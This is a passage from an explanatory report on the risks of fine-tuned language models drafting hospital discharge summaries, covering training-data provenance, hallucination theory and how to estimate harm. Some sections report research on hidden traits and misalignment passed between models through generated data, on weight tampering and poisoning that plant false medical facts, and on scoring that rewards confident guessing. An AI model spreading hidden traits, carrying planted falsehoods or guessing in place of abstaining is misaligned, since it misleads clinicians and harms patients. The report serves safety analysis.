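Giving the model current guidance as a document reduces this risk but does not remove it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the updated text for 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations. A small model, Qwen3-4B, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses but fully applied it in only 58.5%. The strongest model had a gap of 20.1 points between the two rates. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritise the new evidence made it retain less outdated content but did not significantly increase how often it fully applied the revision. The hospital should therefore also remove old summaries that follow withdrawn guidance from the training set.

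Doctors often copy text from one note to the next, so a mistaken allergy entry can appear in the notes for every later admission. If the hospital trains a model on all of these notes, the training data will contain the same mistake many times. If the model's summary repeats the mistake, it will match the chart, so a pharmacist who compares the two will find nothing wrong.

Repetition matters because models learn consistent errors more easily than random ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments on contradictory training data with models of up to about 3 billion weights. The models somewhat favored correct statements over varied errors, but this preference disappeared in nearly every condition when the errors followed a single coherent false rule. A hundred different typing errors in aspirin doses may therefore do less harm than a template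 that inserts the same wrong dose a hundred times. Counting identical sentences across records would find many such templates.

Records may also be accurate but unrepresentative. If children account for 1% of 20,000 admissions, the model is trained on 200 examples of paediatric prescribing, in which doses often depend on body weight. A 20% error rate among those children would add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate, so an average score would hardly show the problem. The hospital needs separate results for each group of patients it plans to use the tool for, and it should not use the tool for groups with too few test charts.

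Finally, test questions can leak into the training data. A model that would otherwise answer 70% of an exam correctly will score 73% if it has memorised a tenth of the questions. Any base model's developer may have collected public medical exams from the web. The hospital can also cause a leak by dividing admissions at random between the training and test sets, because a patient with five admissions may then appear in both. Dividing by patient prevents this, and taking the test charts from a later period also shows how well the tool performs when clinical practice changes.

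### Training data that a model wrote

Some teams, including the DRAFT team, fine-tune on text that another model wrote, and human checking may not catch everything that such text can pass on. The Nature Asia press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues. They instructed GPT-4.1 to favour a certain animal or tree, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the model on those numbers alone. The second model then named the favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the first model had no favourite. Numbers from a misaligned model also passed on misalignment, and Cloud and colleagues call this kind of transfer subliminal learning.

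The effect depends heavily on the set-up and occurred mainly when both models were the same. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no transfer through number sequences between OLMo and Qwen, two models from different families. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary language, unlike numbers, can carry a trait from one architecture to another. Rewording the text does not reliably prevent transfer, because many models in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) acquired the trait from paraphrased data.

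Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. In their experiments on open-weight models, it disappeared when they updated all the weights, and with LoRA it was strongest at intermediate ranks. It also generally required the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input) in training and in use. With rank 32 and matching prompts, a Qwen model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers. With the prompt removed, it did so in 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1.

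This is only partly reassuring for a hospital, which would probably use LoRA and give the model the same instructions in training as on the ward. A more basic uncertainty is whether traits that matter clinically, such as a tendency to leave out side effects, pass on as easily as a liking for wolves, since most of the experiments tested preferences for animals.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a way to find a trait that nobody has named. They take several datasets written by the same model, fine-tune the same base on each separately, and record the change in the weights each time. They then compute a direction

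û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance matrix, which measures how the changes differ between datasets. Skills that some datasets teach more than others vary a lot, so multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks them. A trait that the writing model leaves in everything varies little and remains. Exaggerating the change along û makes the trait show up in unrelated answers, and removing it suppresses the trait with almost no loss of ability. The calculation returns some direction even if there is no trait, so a person still has to look at the results. Egan and colleagues also tested it only on animal preferences.

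A hospital that trains only on summaries written by doctors avoids the problem at first, but once the tool is in use, new records will contain parts of its drafts, as some final letters did in the Dutch hospital that Nadalini studied. If the hospital later retrains the same base model on such letters, the model that drafted the text and the model learning from it will be closely related, which is when subliminal learning works best. The new model would also be trained on ordinary errors that doctors failed to correct. The record system should mark which text a model drafted, because nobody will be able to separate it reliably afterwards.

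### What provenance records prove

Several kinds of record can accompany a dataset or a model. They differ in how much a reader has to take on trust.

| Record | What it contains | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Answers about a dataset: who collected it, why and how, what it covers, how they cleaned it, and which uses suit it | Only that its authors made these statements |
| Model card | A model's intended uses, an outline of its training data, test results and known limits | Only that its authors made these statements, though others may be able to repeat the tests |
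| AI bill of materials | A machine-readable list of the base model, datasets and software, with versions and licences | Which components the supplier declares |
| Signed hash | A short fingerprint of a file, with the signer's digital signature | That the file has not changed since the signer signed it |
| C2PA record | Signed statements about who made a file, with what tool, and what edits followed | That a particular signer made these statements about this exact file |

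A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing even one weight in a model file gives a completely different string. The developer signs the string with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. C2PA, an industry standard used mainly for images and video, combines such a signature with a history of the file.

Signatures protect against tampering with a model's weights. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how changing 1.1% of a model's weights planted false biomedical facts while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. A datasheet would not reveal this because the training data had not changed. Comparing hashes would reveal a change made between the developer's server and the hospital's, but if the model was altered before the developer signed it,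 the signature would still be valid.

A signature does not guarantee that the signed data is accurate. A clinic could sign every summary it produced, including those made from the template with the wrong aspirin dose, and the record of their origin would still be correct. A bill of materials has a similar limitation, since it may correctly list a web crawl as a component even if nobody has read the pages in it.

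### Working back from the model to its data

If the records are missing or in doubt, an investigator can start from the model instead. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a model's answer and finds passages in it that also occur word for word in the training data. It searches an index of several trillion tokens in seconds, keeps the longest and most distinctive matches, and shows the documents they come from. This works for the institute's OLMo models because their training data are public.

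A match shows that the model could have seen the phrase, but not that the document caused the answer. "Aspirin 81 mg daily" must occur in thousands of documents. A model can also combine several sources into a false sentence that occurs in none of them.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to machine learning in 2017, address causes directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if its developer had left out one training example, without repeating the training. If z is one of n training examples and t is the output under investigation, removing z changes the loss on t by approximately

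(1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text a low probability. The gradient ∇L(z) lists the slope of the loss on z with respect to each weight, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how its slopes change as the weights change. Suppose t is the false statement that a patient takes 325 mg of aspirin. A large positive result means that the statement would have been less probable without z in the training data, so z is a possible source of the error.

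The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing one example would move the weights only slightly. Large networks rarely meet the first condition. H is also too big to compute, with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion weights, so it has to be approximated, as researchers at Anthropic did in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion weights. The formula can also miss the causes of the faults described above. If 250 records contain the same error, removing any one of them changes little, so each may receive a low score even though together they caused the fault.

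A simpler option is for the hospital to leave out all the summaries from a suspect clinic, fine-tune again from the base model, and see whether the error disappears. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to make this practical. The hospital should repeat the runs with and without those summaries using different random seeds, since a single pair could differ by chance.

Both methods require the training data, and a developer could hand over the wrong data. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check called proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier the data in the order it was used, the training code and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier repeats the training between some of these copies and checks that the resulting weights are nearly the same. Models also do slightly better on text for a while after training on it, so the verifier can test whether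 each copy does better on the data that the developer says was used just before that copy was saved.

Such a proof would tie a model to its data more firmly than any datasheet. But the developer has to show the data to someone else, and the verifier needs powerful hardware. Because of small numerical differences between computers, the weights never match exactly, so a few undeclared documents might go unnoticed. Even an honest developer could prove that it had trained on a corpus without either side knowing that the corpus contained poisoned data.

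A hospital can apply the same idea to its own fine-tuning with little effort. If it keeps the data, their order, the code, the settings and the random seed, an outside auditor can repeat the fine-tuning and compare the resulting model with the hospital's.

### What base-model developers disclose

The hospital depends on the developer to disclose where the base model's training data came from. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, risks and use. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's from 60 to 31.

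Part of the fall reflects a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators, made several of them stricter and scored four companies for the first time, all of which came in the lower half. It reports a 2025 average of 41, still 4 points above the 2023 figure. Companies have scored poorly on training data in all three editions, so that finding does not depend on the trend.

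Developers who publish their models' weights are more transparent on average, but open weights do not solve the problem. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, scored 26 and DeepSeek 32. Qwen and Meta's Llama are the base models in many of the medical projects described so far. Only IBM, which scored 95, gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data and let bodies such as auditors see it. A hospital that cares most about where the training data came from could choose an IBM model or one of the OLMo models, if it performs well enough on the hospital's charts. Laws that require developers to document their data may give hospitals more models to choose from, but confidential filings such as the FDA's master files would inform only the regulator.

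### Whether records or test results should count for more

Khlaaf and colleagues consider traceable training data essential, at least for military systems. Others would judge the finished model, arguing that any harm to a patient comes from what the model does, whatever its history, and that tests measure this directly.

The unchanged benchmark scores in the Alber experiment count against the second position, because a hospital that relied on them would have accepted a corrupted model. Tian and Rizoiu's results support the same conclusion. After training on false capitals, a model with 9 billion weights lost 4.4 points on MMLU, a broad set of 14,042 exam questions. A model trained on the true capitals lost almost as much, and the 0.3-point difference could easily be chance. The MMLU score therefore reflected the extra training but did not show whether its content was true.

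However, a test of behaviour also exposed the fault in the Alber experiment. Clinicians read what the models wrote about the affected topics and found harmful statements more often. The exams missed the fault because their questions covered other topics in a different format. A hospital that had clinicians check realistic drafts would be using the same kind of test as the clinicians' review.

Alber and colleagues knew where the misinformation was because they had placed it themselves. A hospital would not know which documents were false, and ordinary provenance records would not identify them. An accurate datasheet for the corrupted corpus would still have described it as The Pile, with its papers, books and web pages, because the false articles made up one token in 100,000. A hospital that knows the data include a web crawl can expect errors somewhere, but it could have assumed that without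 the datasheet.

For the base model, testing on the hospital's own task is more useful than any document a developer is likely to supply. Khlaaf and colleagues are right that testing leaves a gap, since no feasible set of tests will find a trigger chosen by an attacker. But full disclosure would also leave most of that gap, because a reader would need to go through nearly two million passages to have a good chance of finding 250 poisoned documents. Protection against that kind of fault has to come from a guard outside the model.

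Records are much more useful for the hospital's own training data, which people can read, correct and trace to a clinic. If a pharmacist discovers that one template contained a wrong dose for three years, the hospital needs good records to find out which versions of the model were trained on it and which patients' summaries those versions drafted.

| Part of the tool | What the hospital can document | What it usually cannot establish |
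|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, version, source and hash of the file; the developer's model card | What text the developer used, what its filters missed, and who wrote the examples for later training |
| Changes by a supplier | The hash of the model before and after; the supplier's signed account of its data | Whether that account is complete, unless the supplier allows an auditor to repeat the training |
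| Fine-tuning data | Which admissions and clinics it includes, which guidance applied at the time, every correction by a pharmacist, and from now on which text a model drafted | Whether each entry in the original chart was true |
| Fine-tuning run | Code, settings, random seed, order of examples and the hash of the result | Exactly which examples caused a particular error |
| Tests | Which patients and dates it kept out of training, and the results for each patient group | Whether the base model had already seen the public exam questions |

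## Why models still state falsehoods, and how often

Better records would not make an adapted model fully truthful, because even a base model trained on error-free text would state some falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this by comparing the task of writing a valid text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid.

### Why writing is at least as hard as judging

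Take all plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, and divide them into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Then build a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every text a probability. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, the text counts as labelled valid. Otherwise it counts as labelled an error. Kalai and colleagues show that

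err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is a measure of poor calibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold with the share of the training data that those texts make up, and takes the difference.

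The proof treats the two kinds of wrong label separately. If the model labels an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. Such mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Suppose the model labels some valid texts as errors, and these texts make up a share s of the training data, and so s/2 of the test. The model must then give texts below the threshold a total probability of at least s − δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so errors must have a total probability of at least s − δ − |V|/|E|.

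For example, suppose a model has never seen one person's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. No date has a probability above the threshold of 1/364, so δ is zero, and the model labels every date an error and gets half the test wrong. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's true error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

Pre-training keeps the calibration error δ small, because it would raise or lower all the probabilities above the threshold together if doing so improved the fit to the training text. A model that never errs on unlearnable facts must have a large δ, which pre-training works against.

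### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from a model's training data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a logbook belong to species that appear in it only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about one in five. Feng and colleagues borrowed an example that applies the same reasoning to birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong.

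The full theorem has some correction terms. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears only once, and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, here 364. With 100 million examples and δ at zero, a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least 18.0%. With one million examples, it guarantees only 7.7%. "At least 20%" is thus an approximation for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model can come close to this limit, so the estimate is not far too low.

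The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that users ask about each one as often as it appears in the training data. Neither assumption holds exactly in a hospital, but the reasoning still applies. The usual doses of aspirin appear in thousands of documents, while the dose adjustment for a drug that treats a few hundred patients worldwide may appear in two or three. Such drugs make up a far larger share of a specialist clinic's questions than of the text on the web, so the model's error rate there could be well above the share of facts that appear once in the training data.

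Site-specific procedures are harder still for a model to get right. Public text may never describe how a particular hospital dilutes a potassium infusion, or the order in which a particular power plant closes its valves before maintenance. A model that answers from memory will probably describe what other sites do, which is plausible but may be dangerous.

A model can learn to copy a dose from a chart because copying follows a regular pattern. Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to models that represent a task badly. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it returned 2 or 3 each time, probably because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted one D. A better model can remove such errors, but a fact missing from the training data has to come from a document.

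### Why the errors survive later training

These bounds apply to base models. Later training can teach a model to abstain (decline to answer) when it is not sure enough. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to teach this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, guessing is always the better strategy because only a guess can earn the point. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit. Letting a model search for documents doesn't change this incentive, since it still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

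*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

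They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can then expect

q − 9(1 − q) = 10q − 9

points from answering. This is positive only if q is above 0.9. An answer that is 95% likely to be right is worth half a point on average, while one that is 80% likely to be right loses a point. On the SimpleQA results above, this penalty would give GPT-5-mini −171 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −671. Both would have done better to abstain throughout, though neither had been told of any penalty.

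Telling a model about the penalty helps only partly. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the scoring rule written into each question. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four still scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. A hospital therefore can't rely on an instruction such as "state a dose only if you are 90% sure".

The same study shows that an effective remedy can lower accuracy, which might lead developers to reject it. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Without a stated scoring rule, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too. With the rule stated, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. This is good evidence that accuracy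 scores discourage caution, but the study did not test how much less often models would hallucinate if developers trained and selected them under the new scoring.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. One of its proofs lists all possible models and all possible questions, pairs them in order, and defines the true answer to each question as something other than the paired model's answer. Every model is then wrong at least once. But because the true answers are defined to contradict the models, the proof doesn't identify any real question that models must get wrong. It also counts every output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know".

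Another of their proofs uses a real problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and input. Suppose a model had to answer yes or no each time and was wrong in only finitely many cases. A programmer could store the corrections in a table, and the model and table together would solve a problem Turing proved unsolvable. The model must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases. The proof does not apply to a model that can decline to answer.

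Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They argue that it is easy to build a model that never hallucinates, since it could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of little use to most people, however, so the dispute is about how many questions a model can answer if it must never be wrong.

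Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that a program that always stops and never gives a wrong answer must abstain on some yes-or-no questions that a standard formal theory of arithmetic settles. The theory settles a question if it can prove or disprove the corresponding statement. A program could eventually answer every such question by searching for a proof or a disproof, but it would run forever on statements that the theory can neither prove nor disprove.

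In sufficiently rich domains, the theorems therefore rule out a system that always answers and is never wrong. They also rule out a system that may abstain but still answers every question in certain large sets correctly. They allow a system that is never wrong but abstains on some questions, and one that answers everything correctly in a simpler domain. Computability is no obstacle to checking whether a draft gives the same dose as the chart, because this is a finite comparison that an ordinary program can make. But Imamura notes that a language model will not necessarily follow a correct algorithm just because one exists.

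A model also has to recognise which of its answers are doubtful, and a more cautious model answers fewer questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model had the lowest error rate among the models compared on a multilingual test of facts. It answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly, but it answered "unsure" to 55.2%. A doctor might accept a blank in one medication list in fifty, but probably not in half of them.

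### How often current models are wrong

OpenAI tests its models on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test counts a response as a hallucination if it contains any error. OpenAI warns against treating the results as rates for ordinary use because the conversations are unusually difficult. The results are evidence of progress, but a hospital cannot use them to predict how many of its drafts will contain errors.

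The card's medical results don't provide an error rate either. On HealthBench Professional, which tests tasks for clinicians, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 after an adjustment for length, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Answers are graded against a marking scheme and can miss points for omissions as well as false statements. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026).

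Relative improvements are also hard to use because they don't show how often a model still hallucinates. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance. That could mean the share of claims that were hallucinated fell from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%.

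The error rate reported for the older GPT-5.2 depends heavily on whether claims or responses are counted. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. A language model with web access judged both, on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. CCStartup's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) adds that the 5.8% rate applies when GPT-5.2 could browse the web, and that it was 10.9% without browsing.

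A discharge summary makes many more claims than a typical chat response. If a draft contains 40 claims, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, the draft has about a 27% chance (1 − 0.992⁴⁰) of containing at least one error. Errors often occur together, which would lower the 27% figure, and a model may be more or less accurate on charts than in conversation.

The choice of denominator can mislead as well. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, counting only the questions it failed to answer correctly. The website Live in the Future lists GPT-5.5 with 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate on this test. The model therefore gave false answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or 37% of all questions, which is about 0.65 false answers for every correct one. The website wrongly concludes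 that the ratio is about 1.5.

Studies of specialist tasks give more direct evidence, though mostly on older or smaller models. In the medical-image test by Cao and Peng, the best of the ten models, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 27.1% of all questions wrongly, and 62% of those that openly suggested a false clinical claim. The Seoul audit, the closest match to the hospital's tool, checked only 50 drafts and found one invention, so the true rate could be from below 0.1% to about 11%.

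In railway software, a second safety-critical field, 5% of the DRAFT answers that were checked needed major changes. This is only a rough guide to how often models state falsehoods, because the answers were training examples rather than the finished tool's output, and a major change may correct an omission or a misreading rather than an invented fact.

| Task and model | Unit counted | Who judged | Information available | Result |
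|---|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation, GPT-5.2 | Claim | AI grader with web access | Web browsing | 0.8% incorrect |
| General conversation, GPT-5.2 | Response | AI grader with web access | Web browsing | 5.8% with a major error |
| Short factual questions, Gemini 3 Pro | Answer | GPT-4.1 | No documents supplied | About 28% wrong |
| Medical images, Qwen3-VL-8B | Question | Comparison with prepared answers | The image | 27.1% wrong |
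| Emergency discharge notes, Seoul model | Draft | The research team | The patient's record | 1 in 50 with an invention |
| Railway software assessment, DRAFT training answers | Answer | Professional assessors | Software documents | About 5% needed major changes |

The rows of the table can't be ranked because both the tasks and the models differ. Kalai and colleagues note that automatic judges add errors by sometimes marking long, incorrect answers as correct. A hospital needs its own count, in which pharmacists record wrong entries per medication and per draft. They need to count blanks separately so that a model can't appear accurate by leaving most of the list empty.

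## What an error rate means for the risk of harm

A count of wrong entries does not tell the hospital how many patients its tool may hurt. Many errors are trivial, and the doctor who signs the summary corrects some of the others. A rough estimate multiplies four quantities:

expected harmful events = summaries × errors per summary × share of errors that are serious × share of serious errors that the reviewer misses

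This is the number of serious errors that leave the hospital. Fewer patients will be harmed, because a family doctor or pharmacist may notice the error, and some errors happen to do no damage.

### The calculation for one hospital

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the second and third quantities. Fifty doctors checked notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of primary-care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

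The study found 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes, 84 of them major, and 1,712 omissions, 286 of them major. Notes averaged 4.23 errors each, and 19.4% of all errors were major. Hallucinations were more likely to be major than omissions (44% against 17%), but omissions were so common that they made up over three-quarters of the major errors.

The other two quantities are assumptions. Suppose the hospital produces 20,000 summaries a year and its doctors miss 12% of the serious errors. The 12% is optimistic. It comes from *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, which reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, or to about an eighth. Then

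20,000 × 4.23 × 0.194 × 0.12 ≈ 1,970

serious errors would leave the hospital each year.

This figure is probably too high for a well-built tool. Asgari and colleagues averaged over 18 set-ups, and one set-up, which first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. One of their best set-ups made only two major errors in 25 notes. But that sample is so small that the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.01 to 0.29 per note, or about 200 to 5,800 major errors in a year's drafts.

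*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers a task closer to the hospital's. At the University of California, San Francisco, 22 senior physicians reviewed two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one written by a model and one by a physician, without knowing which was which. They found an average of 2.91 errors per model-written summary, and judged that six of the 291 errors could cause permanent harm.

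The table repeats the calculation for 20,000 summaries with each set of figures. The last two columns use assumed values for the share of serious errors that reviewers miss.

| Documents | Errors per document | Share serious | Serious errors in drafts | Left if reviewers miss 12% | Left if reviewers miss 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-care notes, all set-ups | 4.23 | 19.4% | 16,400 | 1,970 | 11,500 |
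| Primary-care notes, a leading set-up | 2.28 | 3.5% | 1,600 | 190 | 1,120 |
| Discharge summaries, San Francisco | 2.91 | 2.1% | 1,200 | 140 | 840 |

The first and last rows differ so much partly because "serious" means a possible change of treatment in one and possible permanent harm in the other. A harm estimate is meaningless without a definition of "serious". Both studies also used models from 2024 or earlier, so the hospital should instead use its own counts from the version it runs, though few teams collect them. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 papers on medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

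### How often reviewers miss errors

The last two columns of the table differ almost sixfold although the drafts are the same. The 70% comes from an experiment by Biro and colleagues, described in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary-care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with a model-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors, and epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians (65–75%) failed to deal adequately with each of these. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

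This was a simulation with no real patients, and doctors may check a medication list more carefully than a message. But more than a fifth of the replies were faulty, so the doctors had more reason to be suspicious than they would with a good tool.

Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a test on 100 general-medicine admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the model's summaries than of physicians' summaries, and senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries the model had drafted. The hospital's researchers raised concerns about automation bias, but the junior doctors did not know who had written each draft, so trust in computers can't be the whole explanation. Fluent text alone may make people read less critically.

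Records of editing are a poor substitute for such experiments. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports that doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI-written notes unedited. Many of those notes may have needed no editing, since 94.7% of the notes that physicians assessed had no significant error. The difference between doctors is more worrying. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, and the drafts are unlikely to have varied that much.

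The share of errors that reviewers miss may also rise as the model improves. At the San Francisco rate, a doctor who signs ten summaries a week (an assumed figure) would receive a draft with an error that could cause permanent harm about every 12 days. If a better model made such errors 100 times less often, the same doctor would see one less than once every three years, and would learn from experience to expect correct drafts. If the share missed then rose from 12% to 70%, the number of harmful errors that get past review would fall 17-fold instead of 100-fold. With the same rise in the share missed, a model that made these errors only five times less often would result in slightly more of them getting past review than before.

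None of these experiments varied how often errors occurred, so the size of this effect is a guess. The hospital can measure it by planting known errors in practice drafts at different frequencies and counting how many its doctors correct. It should plant omissions as well as false entries.

### What a clean test record can show

A better model is also harder to measure, because testers may find no dangerous errors at all. The arithmetic that gave about 3,000 clean tests for a failure rate of one in a thousand works for any number of tests. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate p that n clean tests leave plausible is

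p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0.

If the hospital tests 1,000 drafts and finds no dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 60 dangerous drafts a year. If it tests 30,000 and finds none, the upper limit falls to one in 10,000, or two a year. One dangerous error among the 30,000 would raise that limit to about 1.6 in 10,000. If a pharmacist needs 15 minutes to check a draft against the chart, the larger test takes 7,500 hours, more than four years of full-time work.

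IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, each level limits the probability that the function fails when needed. The table compares these limits with the usual target for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft.

| Target | Failure rate must be below | Failure-free testing required |
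|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 30 tests |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 300 tests |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 tests |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 tests |
| Civil aircraft | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

A thousand clean drafts would therefore match SIL 2, and 30,000 would barely reach SIL 4. The match is only numerical, because the standard also governs how engineers design and build the system. The standard recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4. It also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes.

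In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend the aviation target, though it may look extravagant. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose critical system just met the target would still have about a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years. It is hard to show that a system meets the target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

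Finding and fixing bugs does not avoid the problem, because the bugs that remain are the ones that rarely appear. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the failure record of one experimental program and estimated that the last bug that had to be removed would take 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of lasting a further time t is

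t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without a dangerous error. After 1,000 drafts without one, the hospital should put the chance of a dangerous error in the next 1,000 at 50%, and the system would produce those drafts in under three weeks.

An observer needs strong evidence from other sources to be more confident, and Littlewood and Strigini find the usual sources weak. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, they put the expected chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By that formula, a team that has produced five safe versions still has a one-in-seven chance that the sixth will be unsafe. Adding a test without failures to a good track record raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude that aviation would need.

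The hospital does not need to meet aviation's failure-rate target for most errors, and it has an advantage over aircraft makers in testing. Butler and Finelli note that testing can in theory establish very low failure rates for a system that receives few inputs and runs quickly in tests. A discharge-summary tool receives about one chart every 26 minutes and could draft thousands of test summaries overnight. But they add that somebody must still check every answer.

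### Why a thousand tests may count for far fewer

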